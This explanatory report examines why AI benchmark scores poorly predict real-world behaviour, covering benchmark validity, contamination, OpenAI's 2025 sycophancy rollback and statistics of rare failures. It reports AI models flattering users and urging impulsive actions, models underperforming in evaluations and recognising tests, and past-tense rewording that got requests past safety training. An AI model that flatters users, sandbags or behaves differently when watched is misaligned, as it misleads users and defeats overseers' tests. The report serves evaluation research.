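# AI testing and real-world deployment: what tests miss and what it means for regulators

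## How AI systems moved from laboratory tests to public use

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that works out from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction, a recommendation or a piece of text. Researchers and companies judge such systems mostly by controlled tests, in which they give the system a set of tasks, score the results and compare the score with those of other systems. Deployment follows, when the system is used on real people or cases and its outputs have consequences. People bring it problems that no tester tried, and some errors appear only then, so a patient or a benefit claimant may be the one to find them. Governments that want fewer such errors have to decide how far to trust a good test score and how to learn what a system does after release.

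### What the tests were for

For decades, researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, have followed much the same routine. They collect a dataset, such as labelled photographs, and split it in two. The program learns from the larger part. The researchers hold back the rest, called the test set, until the end, so that a program that has only memorised its examples will do badly on it. They publish a score, often the share of right answers, and the next group tries to beat it on the same data. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models like this, is called a benchmark.

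The ImageNet contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, was laboratory testing at its best. Entrants' programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a program named AlexNet left the right label out of its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test photographs, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, and most of the field soon switched to AlexNet's method, deep neural networks. By 2017 the winning error rate was under 3 per cent and the organisers ended the contest. The results settled a dispute about methods but did not certify any program for practical use, so a hospital that wanted to use AlexNet would have had to find out almost everything else about it for itself.

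Benchmarks make AI systems comparable by filtering out real-world variability. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) criticize this in *CIRCLE*, which proposes a procedure for testing AI where people use it. But comparing methods requires this filtering, because if every laboratory tested on its own patients, nobody could tell whether a method did better because of its design or because its patients were easier. The same score can mislead when someone treats it as a forecast of how a product will behave in a clinic.

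### From risk scores to chatbots

In the 2010s, AI reached many people through tools they never saw. Public agencies and hospitals bought or built programs that turned a person's records into a risk score. From August 2016, staff who took calls about possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw a score from 1 to 20 for each family. Epic, a US company that sells software for patient records, offered hospitals a score that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals started using it. Each tool did one task with one kind of record, and a professional usually reviewed the score before it affected anyone.

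OpenAI released ChatGPT, its first consumer product, in November 2022, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. Users decide what to use the chatbot for, with no professional between them and the system. Testers therefore have to guess how a general-purpose chatbot will be used, whereas they know the purpose of a tool such as a sepsis score.

OpenAI reported more than 700 million weekly users at the end of July 2025, 900 million in February 2026 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. More than 100 million of them pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report from December. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that OpenAI's researchers described a method in 2025 that counts distinct logins and, for visitors who do not log in, browser cookies. Under this method, one person with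 two accounts counts twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

Microsoft uses a broader measure, estimating the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI tool, meaning one that produces text, images or other content. Its latest edition covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The 2025 figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The regional split for early 2026 comes from The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), and the second-quarter figure comes from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The 2025 figure for the South is calculated from The Star's report that the gap then grew by 1.5 points.

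| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

Rates vary widely between countries. In the second quarter the rate was above 70 per cent in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3 per cent in Singapore and 33.0 per cent in the United States, which ranked 21st. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that rates across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America were probably still below 10 per cent. The Microsoft researchers blame unequal access to the internet, basic digital skills and electricity. Attitudes also vary. In *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven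 Use*, a Gallup survey of 37 countries, Diego-Rosell (2026) found more optimism than concern overall but high levels of worry in the West.

Microsoft's numbers should also be treated with some caution. They are based on usage data from more than a billion Windows devices, adjusted to account for other devices, as THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) describes. The adjustment presumably matters most where people go online by phone, which includes many poorer countries. Microsoft's figure of 18.8 per cent of the world's roughly 5.3 billion working-age people is about a billion users of all such tools together, and OpenAI was claiming nearly that many for itself at the time. Both figures can be right only if almost everyone who uses any chatbot uses ChatGPT, so one of them is probably inaccurate. The public evidence supports an estimate of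 about a billion users, give or take a few hundred million.

### Model, product and setting

In a chatbot that people ask for health advice, the model is the trained network that turns one piece of text into another, and the product is what the user opens. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software, often including filters that block harmful content. The setting is where the product is used and who uses it. A clinic might have nurses use the chatbot to draft replies to patients and check each one. The clinic is then a deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, as distinct from the developer that built it. Someone with chest pain might instead consult the chatbot alone at two in the morning, with no deployer to check its answers.

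A high score on medical exam questions usually comes from testing a model rather than the product built on it. The product may perform worse, because even seemingly harmless changes to the model can make it less reliable. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave language models extra training to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. These errors were found in experiments, not in use with patients, so better tests can evidently detect a problem that the usual benchmarks missed.

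### What changes after release

Doctors write exam questions that include the important symptom and spell it correctly, but a patient may leave it out or write in a language with little online text for a model to learn from. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia. The cases a system handles in use may also differ from those its makers built or tested it on, for example because a new virus has appeared or a clinic has older patients. Researchers call this dataset shift. Wording alone can also change how a model responds. For example, putting a harmful request in the past tense has got it past a model's safety training.

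Results also depend on the workflow, the chain of people and steps around the system. A nurse may catch the chatbot's mistake, or may trust its fluent answer over their own sounder training. Bengio and colleagues point to research in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people did when working with it. Errors can also do more harm in use than in a test, since a wrong answer about chest pain can lead to a death. Testers can weight their scores to reflect this, but they have to know which errors will matter to whom.

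A fault that is too rare to show up in testing can occur often in public use. Suppose a health chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000. A tester who tries 500 questions has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous answers (0.999 to the power of 500 is 0.606), and needs about 3,000 questions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If the public asks the chatbot a million health questions a day, it gives about 1,000 dangerous answers daily. These figures assume the favourable case, in which the test questions resemble the real ones. Because a small number of models underlie products in health care, finance and education, a single fault can also recur in all of them.

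Test results can also go out of date. Medical guidance changes, and developers update the product, so a score from spring may describe a system that no longer exists by autumn. Users change as well. Schwartz and colleagues stress effects that build up over many conversations, such as a teacher's growing reliance on a chatbot or the psychological harm that some people have linked to heavy use. A test that scores one answer at a time cannot detect these effects.

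### The evaluation gap and the evidence dilemma

The evaluation gap is the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and how it performs in use. Bengio and colleagues write that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk", and they give three reasons. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to measure, a failure of construct validity. Second, even a sound score may be a poor guide to behaviour in practice. In one medical setting, models with strong benchmark results gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers over more than 300,000 interactions, though Bengio and colleagues do not report how often. Third, nobody can write tests for every way a system might fail in the future.

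Tests usually overstate how well a system will perform in real use, but they can also understate it. In experiments, some models have performed worse in evaluations than in other settings, and models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Testers may therefore miss a dangerous ability altogether. Bengio and colleagues drew on work published before December 2025, and models have become much more capable since. A better model may well ask about the missing symptom, but its developer still does not learn what the patient did next.

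Policymakers therefore face an evidence dilemma. They can act on weak evidence and risk locking in a measure that does nothing or does damage, or they can wait and leave people exposed to possible harm. Bengio and colleagues sort the difficulties behind this dilemma into four categories, and all four apply to the health chatbot.

- **Scientific understanding.** Developers cannot fully predict what a model will do after training, or explain why it gave one patient a particular answer.
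- **Information asymmetry.** The developer knows what data went into the model and how it did on internal tests. A health ministry mostly does not. Some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets, and some can hide bad practice.
- **Market failure.** A company that spends three more months on testing may lose customers to a rival, while the cost of bad advice falls on the patient. Whether the developer, the clinic or anyone else must pay for it remains legally unclear.
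- **Institutional design and coordination.** Models improve from month to month and major laws take years. A chatbot from one country also gives advice in others, under different rules.

Better testing would mainly help with the scientific part of the problem. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, Tiedrich (2026) hopes it would lead to "swifter, more confident policy decisions" and sees a consensus forming that the gap must close. Tiedrich was a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, so the agreement between the two publications is not independent. Bengio and colleagues note that the market and institutional problems persist even when evidence is available. A ministry with excellent data on a chatbot's mistakes would still need the power and the staff to address them.

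### Who is vulnerable

Vulnerable groups are people less able to avoid, notice, contest or absorb a system's errors. A benefit claimant cannot avoid the agency's software by going to another agency. A child may not notice that a confident answer is wrong. To contest a decision, people need to know that a system played a part in it, and they need time and often a lawyer. A household with savings can absorb the loss of a payment stopped by mistake until it resumes, but someone in a mental health crisis may be unable to absorb even one bad reply.

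Under this definition, vulnerability depends on the setting as much as on the person. A doctor is more likely to spot a chatbot's mistake about a dose than one about tenancy law. Average scores are a poor measure of how well a chatbot serves vulnerable users. If 2 per cent of its users are in crisis and it fails a third of them, those failures lower its overall success rate by less than one percentage point.

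### The kinds of evidence

Schwartz and colleagues order evaluation methods from scripted computer tests to studies of people in their ordinary surroundings, with methods becoming more realistic but less controlled. Benchmarks are at the controlled end. Developers' pre-release tests are close to them and include red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model misbehave. Much of this testing is offline evaluation, which uses stored prompts or cases and no live users.

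Randomised trials test AI with people. Chance decides which patients, clinicians or pupils get the AI, so a difference between the groups larger than luck would produce is evidence that the AI caused it. Companies run a similar test, the A/B test, in which some live users get a new version and others keep the old one. Pilots are less controlled. A hospital or agency tries the system on its own work, and ideally an outsider rechecks a sample of the live cases. Economists who measure effects in workplaces and labour markets cover far more people, but they can seldom choose who uses AI.

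After release, the evidence depends increasingly on who keeps records. AI companies have logs of what hundreds of millions of people typed, but not of what happened to those people afterwards. Incident reports, which record events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, can be used with lawsuits and public inquiries to reconstruct a single failure in great detail. These sources don't provide an error rate, because nobody counts the uses that went well or the failures that no one reported. Post-deployment monitoring, the systematic collection of evidence on a system's use, errors and effects after release, would supply those counts. Whether anyone does this monitoring depends partly on public bodies, and the evidence about them comes from auditors who examine regulators.

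## Benchmark studies: whether tests measure what they claim

Nobody can observe mathematical reasoning directly, so benchmark makers choose something observable and treat it as a sign of reasoning. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the task is to solve school-level word problems. The metric is exact match, which gives a model a point when its final answer is identical to the stored one. A developer whose model scores 95 per cent may then claim that the model can reason.

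Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat every benchmark as a series of steps from concept to task to metric to claim, any of which can fail. Researchers disagree about what "harmlessness" means, so two tests of it may have little in common. A GSM8K problem requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and a model may fail because it is weak at either of the first two. Exact-match scoring gives no point for "twelve" if the stored answer is "12". Good marks on school problems may not justify a claim about reasoning in general. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but they want more clarity when people use the score to measure logical reasoning.

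Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed to know whether a questionnaire captured something like personality. They look for several properties in a test, four of which are useful for AI benchmarks.

A test has content validity if its questions cover all the important parts of the concept. A test of medical advice with many questions about diagnosis and none about drug doses lacks content validity, even if each question is good. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict later performance. The AIME, an American school maths contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on such problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

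Convergent validity means that tests of the same thing agree. If two tests both measure whether models refuse dangerous requests, a model near the top of one should be near the top of the other. Agreement alone proves little, because two tests can share a flaw. Discriminant validity means that tests of different things give different results. If a test of social bias ranks models almost exactly as a reasoning test does, it may be measuring reasoning instead of bias.

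### What the makers of 445 benchmarks reported

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers check whether their tests measure what they claim. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, cut them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these papers, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered the same set of questions about each.

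Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain request. About 41 per cent used at least some artificial tasks, such as reading invented conversations and answering questions about what the characters believe. Artificial tasks can be useful for isolating an ability, but researchers then need to show that the results also hold for real work. Only 31.2 per cent of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting.

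Just over half of the papers (53.4 per cent) offered evidence of construct validity. That figure is on the high side, since it includes papers that only suggested their design better captured what users want. Most papers (78.2 per cent) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested.

Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model scores 80 per cent on a 500-question benchmark and another scores 82. If the questions are a random sample of those the makers could have asked, each score has a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.5 points (1.96 times the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500), so the second model's lead could easily be due to chance. Comparing the two models question by question would give a more precise answer. A reader given only the two percentages would have to go back to the data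 to do either calculation, and a purchasing department is unlikely to do that.

The review has weaknesses. Two experts coded each of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, which include some of the most influential. Finally, the review establishes that many benchmark makers had not shown that their tests work, but those tests may still be good.

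### Comparing the rankings

One way to check whether tests measure what they claim is to run many models on many tests and see which tests give similar results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of them for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for aspects of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers claimed to measure. They then dropped four that barely separated the best models from the middling ones and four on which the required answer format had distorted the rankings.

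They mainly use the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. Here are invented ranks for five models on three tests, with 1 as the best. On the bias tests, rank 1 goes to the least biased model.

| Model | Reasoning test | Bias test 1 | Bias test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 3 |

If there are no ties, the rank correlation between two tests is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. For five models, this simplifies to 1 − D/20. A correlation of 1 means both tests rank the models in the same order, 0 means the rankings have no relation, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

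The two bias tests differ by 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2 places, so D is 14 and the correlation is 0.3. That is poor agreement for tests of the same thing. Bias test 1 and the reasoning test differ only in the order of A and B, so D is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. This is reason to suspect that bias test 1 mostly measures reasoning. With only five models the pattern could be chance, which is why Desai and colleagues needed dozens. They also accounted for the tendency of models from one family to score alike.

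On the real data, safety tests that shared a label often agreed only weakly. Within refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many pairs of tests had correlations that were near zero or negative. A developer could therefore report a good refusal score from one benchmark while its model did badly on another, and a reader who saw only the word "refusal" would not know.

Low agreement between tests does not necessarily mean that the tests are bad. A model may refuse to help with weapons but agree to help with fraud, so two sound refusal tests could rank it differently. Desai and colleagues also assigned the labels themselves, and broad labels make disagreement more likely. They explicitly decline to treat low agreement as proof of poor construction. That seems right, but low agreement is still a problem for anyone who has to rely on a single score.

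Capability tests had the opposite problem. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with each other, and of the capabilities studied only summarisation stood apart. This does not show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability, because better models are better at most things, just as older schoolchildren have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Kearns (2025), who also co-wrote the 445-benchmark review, found in the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that model size affects scores so strongly that common methods of extracting abilities from them largely measure size. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this common factor. Reasoning and knowledge may well be separate abilities, but high scores on both kinds of test are not two independent pieces of evidence that a model is good.

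The most worrying result for regulators is that BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias, correlates more strongly on average with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues averaged BBQ's correlations with each group of tests, ignoring plus and minus signs, and found a difference of 0.15, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. The same subtraction gives 0.6 for bias test 1 in the invented table, so the real effect is much smaller, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

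This result is about accuracy on BBQ, the share of right answers. BBQ also has a separate bias score, which developers report less often. Recent commercial model releases frequently give BBQ accuracy as their only bias result, so the public may be getting a reasoning score where it expects information about discrimination.

Many open-ended tests use a second language model to grade the answers. Results on these tests tended to agree with one another whatever their subject. When Desai and colleagues considered subject and format together, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Part of a model's apparent safety may be its ability to write answers that another model rates highly.

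The method did clearly separate one pair of concepts, refusal and over-refusal. Refusal tests count how often a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal tests penalise it for turning down harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, as the designers of over-refusal tests expected. So the method can distinguish two concepts when the tests capture them. The overall findings also held when the researchers split the models into those released before and after October 2024, so they are less likely to reflect only old models.

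### A fault that the usual benchmarks missed

A sound benchmark can still be the wrong one to run. One example is the experiment with warm-sounding models that Bengio and colleagues cite, which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) report in full in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite them in a warmer tone without changing the content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o itself and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. All five date from 2024, and their developers have since released stronger models.

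The researchers then asked each original model and its warm version the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Most of the averages in the paper are below its headline increase of 10 to 30 percentage points in errors. Errors rose by 7.4 points on plain questions, 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The higher figures presumably come from particular models and conditions, so an increase of 7 to 12 points is a fairer summary.

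Scores barely changed on three standard benchmarks, which were GSM8K, a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. The exception was the smallest Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so the errors more likely came from warmth than from retraining itself.

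Benchmarks can detect this kind of fault. The medical questions came from MedQA, which is itself a benchmark, and the warm models' error rate on it was 8.6 points higher. The difference was that the researchers chose tests where agreeing with the user could do damage, and added the kind of remarks that real users make. The three standard tests, even as a set, lacked content validity for a chatbot meant to comfort people.

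It is unclear how often the fault occurs in practice. Companies may train their chatbots more carefully than the researchers did, and users may seldom express sadness and a false belief while asking a factual question. Still, Ibrahim and colleagues note that a major developer withdrew an update to a chatbot's personality because of concerns that the chatbot had become too agreeable.

### Saturated and contaminated tests

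Even a valid benchmark can become saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to one another, and to the highest score anyone has achieved, that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models' scores by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the result of that division, so the index rises towards 1 as the gap shrinks. A gap half the size of its standard error gives 0.78. They classed benchmarks with an index of 0.7 or more as highly saturated, and 29 of the 60 met that threshold.

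That number depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so 10,000 questions counted as 100. They did this to stop a few huge tests from dominating, but it also makes saturation easier to find. When they used the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18 per cent of them remained in the same one of five categories. The study is therefore fairly good evidence of which benchmarks are most saturated, but much weaker evidence that nearly half of them are.

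Larger tests resisted saturation better. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the matter. Saturation can also be good news if the test is valid, because leading models that all pass it have probably learned to do the task. The test can still serve as a minimum requirement, though it no longer helps in choosing between those models.

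Benchmarks are replaced quickly. By October 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis had a "legacy" list on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, that included MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and Humanity's Last Exam, published only in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

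Another problem is contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions or answers during training. A clear example from 2026 is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults from public software projects that OpenAI selected in 2024. For each fault, a model has to write a fix that passes a set of automatic checks. The best score rose slowly over six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each of three models from different companies could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test, but it did not estimate how many points that exposure added.

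The checks were also faulty. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, and they found serious defects in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems. One problem's checks required a function with a particular name that was not given in the problem description. The defective problems make up 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, so a model at 80.9 per cent may have been close to the highest score possible without already knowing what the checks required. Contamination raised scores and faulty checks lowered them, and nobody could tell from the total how much each contributed.

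OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, in February, but had changed its mind by July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the replacement's tasks are broken too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. OpenAI has an interest in which coding tests its rivals use, but it is criticising one test it helped to make and another it had endorsed. OpenAI is one of the best-funded developers and still picked a bad benchmark twice, so a small regulator should not expect to do better from the published description alone.

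### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are still worth using despite these problems. Kearns notes that most are public, so anyone can repeat a test and check a developer's result. They also take few resources to run. Desai and colleagues used roughly 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips for a project that covered nearly 3,000 pairings of model and test. No trial with patients could compare 53 models with so few resources. Every model also gets the same questions, which keeps the scores comparable.

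These qualities make benchmarks good for screening. A hospital choosing among ten models can discard the ones that fail basic questions about drug doses before it spends money on a pilot. A developer can rerun the same test after every update and catch a sudden drop in score the same day. Contamination matters less in this second use if the developer compares a model with its own earlier version and has not trained it on the test in between.

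Chowdhury and Kumar argue in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* that public leaderboards encourage developers to train for the test. They have a stake in the argument because they founded or run organisations that offer other kinds of evaluation, but the SWE-bench affair gives it some support. They still see a use for benchmarks later in a product's development, once a team knows what it needs to measure and why.

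### What a regulator may infer from a score

Suppose a developer tells a health regulator that its chatbot scored 92 per cent on a medical exam benchmark. The regulator can infer that the version tested, with the settings used, answered 92 per cent of those questions correctly. If the questions were new to the model and the marking was sound, the regulator can also infer that the model has much of the knowledge the exam covers. But the score does not show that 92 per cent of patients will get good advice, because patients ask different questions and phrase them differently. Trials are needed to find out whether patients end up better off.

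A bad score usually deserves more weight than a good one. If a model gets doses wrong when the question contains everything it needs, it is unlikely to do better with a patient who forgets to mention kidney disease. But a bad score can mislead if the marking is faulty or if the model detects that it is being tested and answers differently, so a regulator should check a sample of the failed questions before rejecting a product.

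Safety scores need the most care because a safety test's name is a poor guide to what it measures. A regulator that receives a BBQ accuracy figure as evidence of fairness should also ask for BBQ's bias score and for results from at least one bias test of a different design. If two refusal tests disagree, averaging their scores would hide useful information about which kinds of request the model accepts on one and refuses on the other. On any safety or capability test, a lead of a point or two means little without a margin of error.

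The regulator should also ask when the test questions were written, whether they could have entered the training data, and whether the developer tested the finished product or only the model inside it. The last question is easy to overlook when a change seems cosmetic. For example, a developer that gives its chatbot a friendlier tone should repeat the accuracy tests when it makes the change, including some questions from users who are upset and mistaken.

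## Developers' tests before release

If a regulator asks how a developer tested its finished product, the developer will mostly describe tests that it designed, ran and marked itself. OpenAI described its process in some detail in May 2025 because it had just had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, within days of releasing it.

### From candidate to release

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new version of a model went through four kinds of check. The company started with offline evaluations of its maths, coding, conversation and personality, and treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. Bean and colleagues want benchmark makers to justify this kind of inference from a metric to a claim.

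Staff who design the models' behaviour also talked to the candidate model, in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", to look for problems that automated tests miss. They relied partly on taste.

Unlike the vibe checks, the safety evaluations could block the release if the results were bad enough. Most of the tests that could do this concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It had some tests for deception and hallucination (inventing false facts), but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. Its most advanced models also underwent red-teaming and tests of whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

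Finally, OpenAI gave the candidate to a small number of users in an A/B test. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies, and their patterns of use.

### The update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, reports that about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. Many of them talked to GPT-4o, the model that the update changed. In the last stage of training, a model writes several replies to a prompt, and reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness and safety. Developers decide how much weight each signal gets, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

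For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, in check.

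An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If one change makes user ratings a fifth of the total, the candid reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If a second change raises that share to two fifths, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8. A developer who tested either change alone would have seen no problem.

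Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, where each change had looked beneficial on its own. The update also altered how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and memory made the flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report the results of removing the changes one at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed to the flattery.

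OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new version of GPT-4o generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Other staff were researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI released the new version because of the good test results, despite some testers' unease.

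The A/B test was a much weaker check than it looked, because OpenAI had relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to judge it. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and testing, so a good test result adds little to what the training ratings already showed. Users may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that has just encouraged their anger.

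The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", in the company's words. Neither of the company's accounts includes an estimate of how many people acted on what the model told them.

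Live use exposed in a weekend the flattery that the release process had let through. This is a good reason to watch a system closely after release, but flattery is easy for users to spot and complain about. They would be much slower to notice a chatbot that slightly understated the risks of drug interactions.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to spot checks, let some users try new versions early in an "alpha" phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

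OpenAI has kept at least some of these promises. It published sycophancy results with GPT-5 in August 2025, and in September 2026 it cancelled a model partly because of deception, which it had previously mostly just tracked. The other promises are hard for outsiders to check. The company said it would hold alpha trials "in some cases", which a single trial would satisfy. Only its staff know whether a tester's unease would now outweigh good A/B test results.

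### What a clean result rules out

A decent sycophancy test would probably have caught the April fault, because the fault was common. Rare faults are harder to catch. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent trials of a chatbot's replies to people in crisis and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. That chance is 5 per cent when p is 0.00299, or about 3 in 1,000, and smaller when p is higher. Statisticians call 0.00299 the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. For other large numbers of trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the exact bound, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

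If 800 million people use the chatbot each week, fewer than now use ChatGPT, and each has one such exchange, the upper bounds still allow a great many failures:

| Trials with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Weekly failures it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 2.4 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 24,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 240 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. Assuming one exchange per user is far too high for conversations about a crisis. Companies' usage records give some idea of the real share. If 1 per cent of users have such a conversation each week, 1,000 trials without a failure would still be consistent with up to 24,000 failures a week.

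The calculation also favours the developer by assuming that the trials are independent, that they resemble real conversations, and that whoever marks the replies notices every failure. If the developer made its 1,000 prompts by rewording 50 basic scenarios, it may have learned little more than it would have from 50 trials, and the upper bound for 50 trials with no failures is nearly 6 per cent. If the marker misses half of the failures, the bound doubles.

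Running more trials can lower the upper bound on how often a fault occurs, and automated trials take little effort to run. Red-teaming can find a rare fault in far fewer attempts because testers look for it deliberately, but their success rate is a poor measure of how often ordinary users will encounter it. A waiting period before release would lower the bound only if someone used the time to run more trials.

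If OpenAI's A/B test had included one in every 1,000 ChatGPT users in April 2025, it would have involved 500,000 people, enough to encounter many rare faults. But OpenAI was looking at aggregate ratings and usage, which a few hundred terrible conversations would barely change. To find those conversations, it would have had to search for the particular fault, which requires knowing roughly what to look for.

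### Models that recognise a test

Testing before release relies on a model behaving the same way in a test as it does in use. Some models can tell the difference at least some of the time, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Details such as a scenario tidier than real life, or an invented company facing a contrived dilemma, can give a test away. Even a model that isn't scheming may behave better in tests if its training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests.

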